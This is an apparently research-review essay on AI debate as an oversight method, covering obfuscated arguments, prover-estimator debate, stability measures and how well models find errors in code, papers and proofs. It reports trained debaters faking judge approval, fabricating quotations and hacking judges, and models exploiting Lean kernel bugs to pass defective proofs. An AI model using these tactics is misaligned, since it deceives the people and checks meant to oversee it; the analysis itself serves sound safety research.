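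Another example raises doubts about what persuaded the judge. The question was how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. A critic tested the program's formula on a tree with two branches of length one. The formula gives 6, and the critic said the right value was 4. The judge gave the proposer no chance of winning. The right value is 5, so the verdict was correct because the formula was wrong, but the judge had accepted a counterexample with a mistake in it.

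### Training with sub-claims

None of these debates split a claim into sub-claims, but Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to do this in *When Debate Fails*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used the prover-estimator protocol, in which a prover divides a claim into sub-claims and an estimator gives each a probability of being true.

The prover and the estimator both began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and the questions came from the QuALITY reading dataset. A stronger model checked the final sub-claims. The estimator was trained to give probabilities close to those verdicts, and the prover earned reward partly by finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged.

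Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters but saw no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the story.

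According to the abstract, the agents fell into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The detailed results better support the description of strategies that conveyed no information. The trained prover's outputs barely differed from the original model's, so there is little sign that it had learned to exploit anything.

Guan and Hou describe the failure as a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can achieve. They say scale alone does not explain it, though they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They also acknowledge that their debates were too shallow for the situations where obfuscation arises, that they did not measure obfuscation, and that learning failed even without an adversarial prover. Their experiment therefore shows that training this protocol is difficult, but it could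 not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

### Are any of these failures obfuscation?

Unlike an obfuscated argument, most of the tactics that these debaters learned would leave an able opponent with something definite to show the judge.

| Tactic | What an able opponent could show |
|---|---|
| The proposer writes fake approval from the judge or critic | The proposer wrote the approval |
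| The critic makes up a quotation | The line does not appear in the solution |
| The critic exploits an ambiguity in the question | The ordinary meaning of the wording |
| The critic says that a correct solution is incomplete but names no gap | Nothing specific |

The tactic in the last row resembles the second half of Barnes and Christiano's definition, an unspecific objection to a true argument. One of the DeepMind team's prompts encouraged a similar tactic. If the critic could find no mistake, the prompt instructed it not to concede, because it might have missed one, and to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. This makes sense when the argument is obfuscated, but it also suits a critic attacking a sound argument. Training led to the same behaviour even when the prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions.

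The resemblance is limited, because these solutions are short enough to check in full. The stronger judge in the July experiment could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly when training began. It too started rejecting more correct solutions as the critics trained, though more slowly. This is judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues call preventing it an open challenge for debate training.

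Still, if a debater can defeat a one-page solution with vague accusations, the same tactic should work even better against a correct argument with a thousand steps.

### Why did nobody report it?

Obfuscation may not be the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues tested this indirectly by telling some proposers to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle error in an otherwise careful solution. These proposers were inaccurate at first, but training brought them to about the same peak accuracy as the others. The researchers suggest that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

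Even a successful deception in that test would not have been an obfuscated argument, because the proposer could have located the error it had planted. But the result does show that on problems the model can solve, the reward favours a correct solution, which is safer than a hidden mistake. Hard-to-find errors benefit a proposer mainly on problems it can't solve, which were about a quarter of the total at peak accuracy.

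Another possibility is that simpler tricks or short outputs kept obfuscation from appearing. A critic that can win almost every debate by using capital letters gains little from learning a more elaborate strategy. This explanation fits the July experiment and the runs with a weakened judge. It fits DeepMind's main experiment less well, because the word limits removed much of the advantage of these tricks, and the proposers still did not become steadily better at passing off wrong answers as correct.

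Short outputs are also only a partial explanation. The July experiment limited both sides, but DeepMind set no word limit on the proposer's solution. The 150-word limit on critiques should have helped a proposer whose solution had a subtle error, since the critic had little room to explain it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that restricting the critic to prevent hacking may also rule out some substantive critiques, so that the judge misses subtle flaws.

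The first explanation therefore seems more likely for short mathematics problems, where a critic can solve the problem instead of looking for the error. This gives little reassurance about long arguments on questions that nobody can solve in a page, and the only experiment with trees of sub-claims used models that could barely construct them.

### What the measurements could detect

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the correct answers. If *TP* is the number of correct solutions accepted, *TN* wrong solutions rejected, *FP* wrong solutions accepted and *FN* correct solutions rejected, the coefficient is

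(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 50 of those and 15 of the 40 wrong ones. Its score is about 0.47. The score, accuracy and reward would be the same whether all 15 wrong acceptances came from fake approval or from errors that the critic had searched for and could not find.

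These measures can still bound how much successful obfuscation might have grown. If proposers had become steadily better at it, the judge would have accepted more wrong answers and its score would probably have fallen, as it did without a critic. With a critic, the score stayed stable for much longer. The researchers also tested proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training and found no consistent improvement by either side after about 40% of the run, so it is unlikely that either side discovered a powerful new strategy late in training.

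A low, constant rate of obfuscation could have gone unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy stopped improving before it reached the level achieved by training on correct answers. Their partly automated analysis of transcripts found conspicuous behaviour such as impersonation and made-up quotations. An obfuscated solution would be much harder to notice, because it would look like an ordinary long, incorrect solution.

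One of their side experiments, which came closer to the right measurement, kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. This suggests that a critic could often recognise a wrong solution without being able to convince the judge. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would be in the same position, but so would one facing a stubborn or inconsistent judge, the causes Kenton and colleagues suggest. Checking whether the critic had named the real error in the debates it lost would help distinguish these explanations, but they did not analyse those critiques in detail.

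## Which features of a question let the honest debater win?

None of the experiments tested a long argument about a question that nobody can settle in a page. Theorists have instead asked what must be true of an argument for an honest debater to be sure of winning with it. They have identified properties that are more precise than "realistic" or "contrived" and that someone could check for a particular question, such as how much the conclusion changes when one step is wrong.

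### Writing out every step

The simplest guarantee comes from giving up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a game in which one debater writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Obfuscation does not arise here because the debaters can predict what a person would say about every step, so an honest opponent can read through the argument and find the false step.

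One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A debater leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes that estimate, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if roughly 75% of them see the flaw.

Using probabilities lets small errors build up. In an argument with a million steps, a debater could shift every probability by a millionth and still change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the conclusion never moves by more than *K* times the largest change in any single judgement. The number of human judgements they need grows with *K*². This is manageable if *K* is 3. But *K* can be close to the number of steps, and then having people read the whole argument would take less work.

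The larger drawback is that the whole argument has to be written out. A model may answer a question with a shortcut it learned from an enormous number of examples. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that a version of this shortcut that people could check would be about as long as the model's whole training data. Recursion avoids this length but makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

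The post explores how an opponent could test a suspected bluff by inventing a similar problem to which it secretly knows the answer, then putting it to a fresh copy of the debater. In the RSA-2048 example, the opponent would multiply two primes of its own and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, it has claimed knowledge it doesn't have. But for some problems, the opponent has no way to create a similar one with a known answer. A reader also pointed out that the copy could just say it didn't know. The reply was that nobody yet had a useful way to show that the invented problem was as hard as the real one.

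### Making the prover find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but changes who has to locate the flaw. In the current version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
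3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. It can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the opposite.
5. The prover chooses a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim as the new claim.
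6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining sub-claim directly. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards grow each round, so a prover who has always been honest can make up for earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the judge contradicts the estimator.

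Suppose that the prover defends a false claim with a chain of 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and that neither side knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, the honest opponent has to guess the false step and is right once in 100 tries. An honest estimator can instead report that the claim is false, that exactly one step is false, and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so the prover can't exploit a contradiction between them. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, the judge will find the step true 99 times out of 100. The prover gains 0.01 each of those times and loses 0.99 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

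Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it knows the answers to the sub-claims and its argument is stable enough. They also prove that for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 70% of the time can expect at most about 70% of what it could have secured by always being right.

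The estimator's guarantee does not depend on stability. When stability fails, false claims still lose on average, but true ones may lose too.

These results concern averages over many questions, and the proof doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator. It tailors the estimator to one particular prover, using a procedure that nobody could run because it needs the correct answers at every stage. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but not that training would find one. The bound on the estimator's size is modest only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound grows by a factor of about eight with each extra sub-claim in a round. Five sub-claims multiply it by about 33,000, and ten by about a billion.

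The original version of the main theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

### Chains and parallel evidence

If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to hold, and the steps are independent and each 99% certain, the chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If each step is 99.9% certain, the chance is about 0.90. A judge who can't tell 99% from 99.9% on a single step therefore can't tell whether the conclusion is probably false or very probably true.

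The judge's errors matter much less when the evidence is parallel. Suppose any one of five independent lines of evidence would be enough to establish the conclusion, and the judge estimates that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is then 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If each really has a 30% chance of being wrong, that rises only to about 0.0024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this difference with a number, ρ, which is lower for sturdier arguments. Suppose the chance of being wrong about any one sub-claim is at most some small ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of being wrong about the conclusion is then at most ρ times ε, however the mistakes are correlated.

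| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|
| Any one of five true sub-claims is enough | 1 |
| Most studies must favour a drug, and two thirds do | 4 |
| All 100 steps must be true | 100 |

The definition has to allow for mistakes that occur together because supposedly separate lines of evidence often share a weakness. If all five lines depended on the same faulty instrument, they could all be wrong together 20% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible under the definition they used then. But they did not settle when debaters can find such evidence, or whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

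A true argument needs stability because an estimator can lie too. The minimum reward for an honest prover with a stable argument is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. If the rules set ρ at 4 and allow one round, the minimum is 1/16, ignoring any drawbacks of having so many sub-claims in one round.

| Claim and argument | What the estimator says about the claim | Prover's average reward |
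|---|---|---|
| True, with either argument below | True | 0.0625 |
| True, because 40 of 60 studies favour the drug | False (a lie) | 0.25 |
| True, by a chain of 100 true steps | False (a lie) | 0.01 |
| False, by a chain of 100 steps with one hidden error | False | 0 |

To deny that most of the studies favour the drug, the estimator has to cast doubt on ten of the 40 favourable ones. If it spreads that doubt evenly across all 40, it gives each a 75% chance of being sound, and the prover can gain 0.25 by picking any of them. The estimator then loses more by lying than it would by being honest. With the chain, the estimator needs only 1% of doubt about each step, so the prover gains just 0.01 and the estimator does better by lying.

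The last two rows of the table are also very hard to tell apart. In 99 out of 100 debates about the false claim, the prover earns 0.01, the same as it would for the true claim. An estimator that can defeat the false chain can also defeat the true one.

If the designers set ρ at 100, an honest prover with a chain of 100 steps would have its guarantee, but the minimum reward for being right would be 0.0001, and training would need a vast number of debates to learn anything from it. The corrected version therefore doesn't strictly forbid fragile arguments, but with a reward this small, the protocol does no better than ordinary recursive debate with an opponent who picks steps at random.

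A similar condition appears in work on debate's alternatives. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how a single AI system, without a second debater, could convince a checker who asks a human expert or a database only a few questions. One of their methods works if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction of the answers wrong, because the checker can then rely on spot checks. They cite an earlier proof that this shortcut isn't available in general, because the checker has to verify every answer when the conclusion depends on all of them being right.

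Chen and colleagues think it is natural to ask for robustness, since human judgement is unreliable and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest adding it where it is missing, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would reduce careless mistakes by the judges, but a chain would be just as fragile, because its conclusion would still depend on every step being true.

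### Stability is not enough

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the combination of stability and compactness matters, and that a debater can trade one for the other. Irving listed the full requirements as stability, compactness and "A-provability", meaning that the prover knows how to answer the sub-claims correctly.

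Compactness matters because errors can grow at every level of an argument. When ρ is 4, an honest prover's minimum reward falls from 1/256 after three rounds of splitting to about one in four million after ten. Even a well-supported claim is hard to reward if the judge needs many rounds to reach statements it can assess reliably. Barnes described the underlying quantity as how quickly exploring the argument tree provides evidence about which debater is dishonest.

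That rate also depends on whether a partial search yields useful information. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that weak forms of obfuscation are common in tasks such as finding the best option, where a debater offers its best answer so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. The judge could settle most of these cases by giving each side extra resources in turn and seeing whether the answer changed. Factoring is different because a search that hasn't yet found a factor provides nothing useful. It is still unclear whether this happens only in problems with some special structure that an opponent could exploit.

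A-provability rules out the mathematical trick of rewriting a long computation so that one mistake would show up in many places, which produces plenty of apparently independent evidence. Irving pointed out that without this requirement, the trick could make any problem look stable. The requirement blocks the trick because the prover would have to answer questions about the rewritten computation that it cannot answer.

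The requirement also excludes some things that experts know well. For example, a physicist who relies on a conservation law may be unable to answer the sub-claims in a layperson's version of the argument, and so needs a different argument, such as a short one from the law itself.

The theory also assumes that the two debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as Irving said when a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. He thought this assumption should hold if the debaters are similar models and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or the information it was working from. He did not expect it to hold if the prover is much stronger or a very different model.

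### How sensitive is a single answer?

Prover-estimator debate offers little assurance about any one question, because its protection against false claims works only on average. Li and colleagues have since proposed a protocol that works one question at a time for the same kinds of problem. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims and states which are true. If small errors in these statements could too easily overturn the conclusion, the opponent demonstrates this and the defender loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues from there. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

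The opponent only has to understand how the argument fits together well enough to choose a sensible sample of sub-claims, without knowing which one is false.

Their measure of sensitivity is equivalent to ρ, and their example shows how much it can vary. Suppose the debaters agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If the defender says 66 do, but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or unsupportive. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of choosing a bad one. The other rows of the table use the same arithmetic.

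| Papers said to support the claim | Bad papers needed to overturn it | Chance that one random pick is bad | Sensitivity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

A dishonest defender would prefer to report 50 papers, since it would then need only one lie. If the limit on ρ is 4, reporting 50 loses immediately. To pass the test, the defender has to report at least 66, which takes many more lies and makes each pick riskier for it.

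An honest defender also loses if exactly 50 papers really support the claim. Every row has the same question, papers and counting rule, but the honest side can win only when there is a clear majority. So it is a mistake to classify whole subjects as stable or fragile. Even on similar questions, counting papers can support a stable argument only if the literature leans heavily one way.

If each of three rounds has 99 sub-claims and a sensitivity of 4, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates would raise that chance to 95%. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 judgements.

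Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can ask people questions but can't inspect how they reach their answers. For a conjunctive tree with two branches at each of ten levels, like the formal logic tree with 1,024 leaves, ρ is 2 at every split, so their formula implies that a checker needs at least 922 judgements to be right 95% of the time. If the best argument for a true answer has that form, better debating rules will not save much work.

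The proof assumes that the only way to learn about a leaf is to ask about it. An opponent who already knew which branch contained the flaw would need far fewer questions, and Li and colleagues mention using the opponent's knowledge as a possible way past the limit. They also assume that the debaters have agreed on a rule for combining the sub-claims and that people can easily verify it. A majority vote among papers may sometimes be a reasonable rule. But in the earlier example about the slow web service, the debaters could dispute the rule that if the database was already slow, the update was not to blame. On open-ended questions, agreeing on a rule could be as hard as answering the question.

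### "Only completeness"

When the first version of prover-estimator debate appeared in 2025, Barnes praised the formal work but thought the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, asked why she did not think the result should change people's views much. He wondered whether she already knew that obfuscated arguments "should only pose a problem for completeness", or whether she thought the estimator in the proof was too inefficient to matter in practice. In the first case, he thought the work should still be news to most people familiar with the issue.

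Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness, because the hard part was telling a certain class of honest arguments apart from dishonest obfuscated ones. Anyone could achieve soundness alone by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

Pfau has a point, because the new protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. The estimator can defeat a false argument that would have stood under the 2019 rules, and it can still accept a large recursive argument if that argument is stable. Where the old rules could have rewarded lies, the new protocol instead fails to reward some truths. But Barnes is right about the remaining problem. The honest physics trees were long and conjunctive, so the protocol would reject or barely reward them, just as it would the dishonest ones.

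Rejecting true but fragile arguments has drawbacks. If a model can defend a correct answer only with a long chain of arguments, it gets hardly more reward for that answer than for a wrong one, so training gives it little reason to offer the correct one. If many valuable answers are like this, developers may turn to a less careful method that does produce answers. People may also have to make decisions without the correct answer, even though the model could have given it.

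The loss can be greater for a claim than for its opposite. The claim that a list of 100 statements contains no errors depends on all 100 of them, while the claim that it contains an error needs only one example, and has a sensitivity of 1 if a debater can name it. A protocol that rejects fragile arguments will therefore accept a claim that a specific fault exists more readily than a claim that there are none. This is often the safer bias, but an honest debater then has no way to show that something is free of faults.

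Barnes still saw reasons for hope. She thought it plausible that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know, and that the honest debaters in 2020 had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If they had used the wrong tactics, the physics debates are weaker evidence about physics questions than they seemed. She did not claim that they had, and nobody has rewritten the honest debaters' argument trees to find out.

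She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw. For example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the proof of a primality test is correct, but has no idea which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. With such a protocol, judges could trust some long, fragile arguments, because the opponent would have found the flaw in a false argument of the same kind. The limit proved by Li and colleagues does not rule this out, since it does not account for what the opponent already knows, but none of the protocols described here can distinguish the two cases.

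Brown-Cohen and colleagues divide questions differently. They suggest that the questions that matter may be either precise, like mathematical proofs, or based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Debaters could then give the precise parts to a program that checks proofs and debate only the rest. They describe this as an optimistic hope, and this approach would not help with arguments that are both fragile and too informal for a program to check.

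### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Part of the argument compares debate with an ideal process in which the debaters explore every branch of an argument and judges rule on all of them. This process would take too many resources to run, so debate has to produce nearly the same answers with far fewer.

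Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the "primary failure mode" for only that part of the safety case. The ideal process would eventually reach the false step, while a debate that follows one path would probably miss it. They relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to deal with this. The safety case as a whole has other serious gaps, including models that avoid trying certain strategies during training and judges who make systematic mistakes.

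Stability is a separate claim in the case. Training can only approximate the ideal process, so the conclusions must not change when the probabilities shift slightly. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support this claim and left its evidence box blank. They note that a question without a stable argument would get no answer, which is safe, but that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened to a large share of the questions people need answered.

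## Do real questions about code, science and policy have those features?

An honest debater is most at risk when the opposing argument fails only at one hidden step, nothing outside the argument helps to establish the truth, and an expert would not know where to look for the mistake. Questions in the same field can differ on all three conditions. The hospital system, bridge coating and tram line discussed here are invented, and the conclusions about them come from reasoning. Real errors in programs, papers and proofs provide a partial check on that reasoning.

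### Code

An obfuscated argument is unlikely to succeed when the question is whether one function in a hospital's patient-records system returns the right age for a given date of birth. The code may be confusing, but a debater can run it, and one wrong output settles the question, as it did in the programming-contest debates.

The second question is whether the whole system is free of serious vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that would let an outsider read or change patient records. Suppose the system has 1,000 components and each has an independent 0.5% chance of containing such a flaw. The chance that none does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An honest debater can therefore be almost certain that the system has a serious vulnerability while thinking that each component is 99.5% likely to be fine.

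The dishonest debater argues that the system is safe because the login page is safe, the search box is safe, the image viewer handles damaged files safely, and so on for every component. A judge who picks 20 components at random has only about a 10% chance of including a flawed one, and would still have to recognise the flaw. This argument meets most of the conditions for obfuscation, and the dishonest debater could build it without any cunning, just by listing the parts of the system.

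The honest debater has other evidence. It can make the short, good argument that systems of this size nearly always contain serious flaws, though the dishonest debater will reply that this system is an exception. If patient records that existed nowhere else have turned up for sale, the honest debater can point to those too, and the remaining dispute is whether an employee could have copied them. An expert would also have some idea of where to look, since code that reads files from strangers is more likely to contain a serious flaw than code that prints appointment letters.

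The harder case for debate is a safe system, because its defender needs every item on the list to be true. But human security auditors can't prove that a large system has no flaws either. They usually make a smaller claim, for example that four specialists spent six weeks on the system and found nothing serious. Engineers can also change what the argument depends on. If the image viewer runs in an isolated process that can't reach the records, a flaw in the viewer matters much less, and the debaters can argue about the isolation instead.

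Real vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years. Heartbleed, a missing length check in the OpenSSL encryption library, exposed the memory of web servers for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Shellshock, a flaw in the Bash command interpreter, was about 25 years old when it was discovered the same year. Anyone could read the code of both programs, but experts may not have studied the relevant lines. Once someone had found each flaw, a short test could demonstrate it.

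Models can now find flaws in some of the most carefully written software. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), an essay on norms for mathematical research, reports that language models have found bugs in proof checkers, including in the small core program (the kernel) of Lean, and used them to get defective proofs accepted. A model that exploits such a bug knows where it is, so this is ordinary deception rather than obfuscation. The models' success in finding these bugs also suggests that an equally skilled opponent would have a reasonable chance of finding them. Neither the old vulnerabilities nor the proof-checker bugs show how often a capable, motivated opponent would miss a flaw in a large system.

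### Science

Suppose an engineer asks whether a new coating will protect steel bridges from rust for fifty years, and the right answer is no. The dishonest debater's case begins with samples that spent six months in a hot, salty test chamber. It also depends on dozens of further claims, such as that six months in the chamber equals fifty years outdoors, that heat speeds up rusting without changing its chemistry, and that the samples had the same surface as real girders. If the conversion to outdoor years is wrong, the conclusion fails even if every other step is true.

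The honest debater has photographs of a bridge that received the coating eight years ago and is already rusting. They give the judge a separate and much shorter reason to reject the laboratory argument's conclusion, though they don't show which step of that argument went wrong. If the dishonest debater says that workers applied the coating badly, the judge can check the maintenance record or a second bridge without returning to the laboratory argument.

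Without the evidence from the bridge, the honest debater is in a much weaker position. An experienced chemist may feel that chamber tests of this kind are usually too optimistic but be unable to explain why this one is. The same question could therefore produce an obfuscated argument when the coating is new and a short, decisive debate eight years later. Failed replications provide similar evidence in laboratory science, since they show that a result is wrong without showing what caused the error.

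A mathematical proof can be more fragile. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how one wrong intermediate claim can make a whole proof unsound with no visible sign of the error, even though the later steps are locally valid. The theorem may still be provable another way.

*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates published papers on economics and computation into Lean, had found small bugs, unstated assumptions and incorrect proofs of true theorems, but no fatal mistakes, when its developers wrote about it. A model then found new proofs of those theorems. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, likewise reports many errors and omissions in the original proof, all of which he dealt with in the formal version.

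This creates a different risk for debate, which is that a judge may reject a true theorem because a critic has found a real gap in its proof. The defender can often respond by repairing the faulty step, which is much easier once the critic has located it.

### An error that lasted forty years

Some errors do make a published result false. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) discusses Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. In May 2026, Toda and a co-author published a counterexample to one of Tirole's propositions and showed that the proposition holds under additional assumptions.

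The faulty step is easy to describe. The proof shows that a certain quantity shrinks to zero and concludes from this that the interest rate must settle at the level it would have in a simpler economy. This doesn't follow in one of the proof's three cases, because the interest rate could instead grow without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to nothing.

Toda asked several AI systems whether the proof was correct, and at first each accepted all or most of the result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then defended the faulty step against repeated objections, citing first a stability condition that held only near one point, then a property of the simpler economy, and then a standard assumption about the productivity of capital. It gave in only when Toda uploaded the published counterexample. To a layperson judging the exchange, Gemini would have looked like a patient expert who could answer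 every question.

Toda tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with its memory and web search turned off. Its first answer was that the result was correct but the proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda asked why the interest rate had to settle, its answer identified the problem in the right case. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample different from the published one, with a complete proof. Toda concludes that a model makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not locate the flaw.

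That conclusion fits the 1985 paper better than another paper he tested. A 1992 proof by Narayana Kocherlakota depends on a mistaken idea about sequences that do not converge. Asked once to check the proof, ChatGPT Pro found the error and gave the counterexample sin(log(*t* + 1)), which keeps swinging between −1 and 1 in smaller and smaller steps. It also gave a correct proof of the original statement, but a correction had appeared in 2023, so the model may have seen it in training.

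Errors like Tirole's show that capable readers can miss a flaw for decades, but not that a debater could plant one on demand or that an honest expert opponent would miss it. Tirole's readers had no reason to think the proposition was false, and few had anything to gain by checking it. The argument also has only three cases, so readers given the counterexample in 1985 and asked which step was wrong might have found the error in an afternoon.

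### How often do models find the error?

Researchers have built several tests of whether models can find errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, ranging from wrong derivations to duplicated images. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. If an honest debater had that record, only about one in 16 of its objections would be right, which would help a judge little more than doubting every step.

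Repeated attempts helped less than one might hope. By a slightly different measure, o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average in a single run and 37.8% in four runs. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%. Some errors must therefore have been much harder to find than others, and extra runs did little to expose them.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on the 29 equation or proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into sections and spends more effort on the difficult ones, found 26. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while the tool built a counterexample that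 invalidated the main theorem.

Error detection has improved since 2025, but by less than the two scores suggest. The 21.1% covers every type of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, and o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted equivalent descriptions of an error. Their tool could search the web, so it might have found a retraction notice. With only 29 errors, a score of 26 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

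These tests use mistakes that people made by accident. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert deliberate errors into papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial changes. GPT-5 was the best at finding the 713 errors. It included the passage with the error in its top three guesses 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1%.

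This is the closest evidence that a model can insert a flaw on demand, and models from 2025 could often do so without another model noticing. It differs from obfuscation because the model that inserted the error knew where it was. The model searching for the error also had no independent reason to think the claim was false, whereas an honest debater would. But a flaw that only the dishonest debater can find is just as harmful to a judge as one that neither debater can find.

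Measured detection rates could also help an honest debater convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw. If the judge begins with a probability *p* that the argument has a fatal flaw, and the critic finds a fraction *d* of such flaws, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The table starts from even odds.

| Errors | System | Share found | Chance of a flaw after a failed search |
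|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all types | o3 | 21.1% | 44% |
| Planted in conference papers | GPT-5, ten suspects | 39.1% | 38% |
| SPOT, equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55.2% | 31% |
| SPOT, equations and proofs | Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% | 9% |

If o3 searches an argument and finds no flaw, that should barely change the judge's mind, but if the Paper Assistant Tool finds none, that is strong evidence that the argument is sound. The calculation assumes that the judge can dismiss false alarms, which is optimistic. Jayaram and colleagues also gave the tool to authors who were about to submit papers to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Only 55.8% of the 124 who answered a survey said its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

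A dishonest debater would also choose arguments with flaws that critics usually miss, so the rate at which critics catch accidental errors would overstate the protection against dishonest arguments. For the same reason, a judge couldn't rely on one overall rate for all arguments.

Critics that do well on SPOT can still miss errors in research-level proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number-theory paper in which 12 rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped to develop, then found an error using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. The system also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu has an interest in these comparisons, and one paper is a small sample. But if the account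 is right, existing models could find the flaw, and the main obstacle was how they had searched for it.

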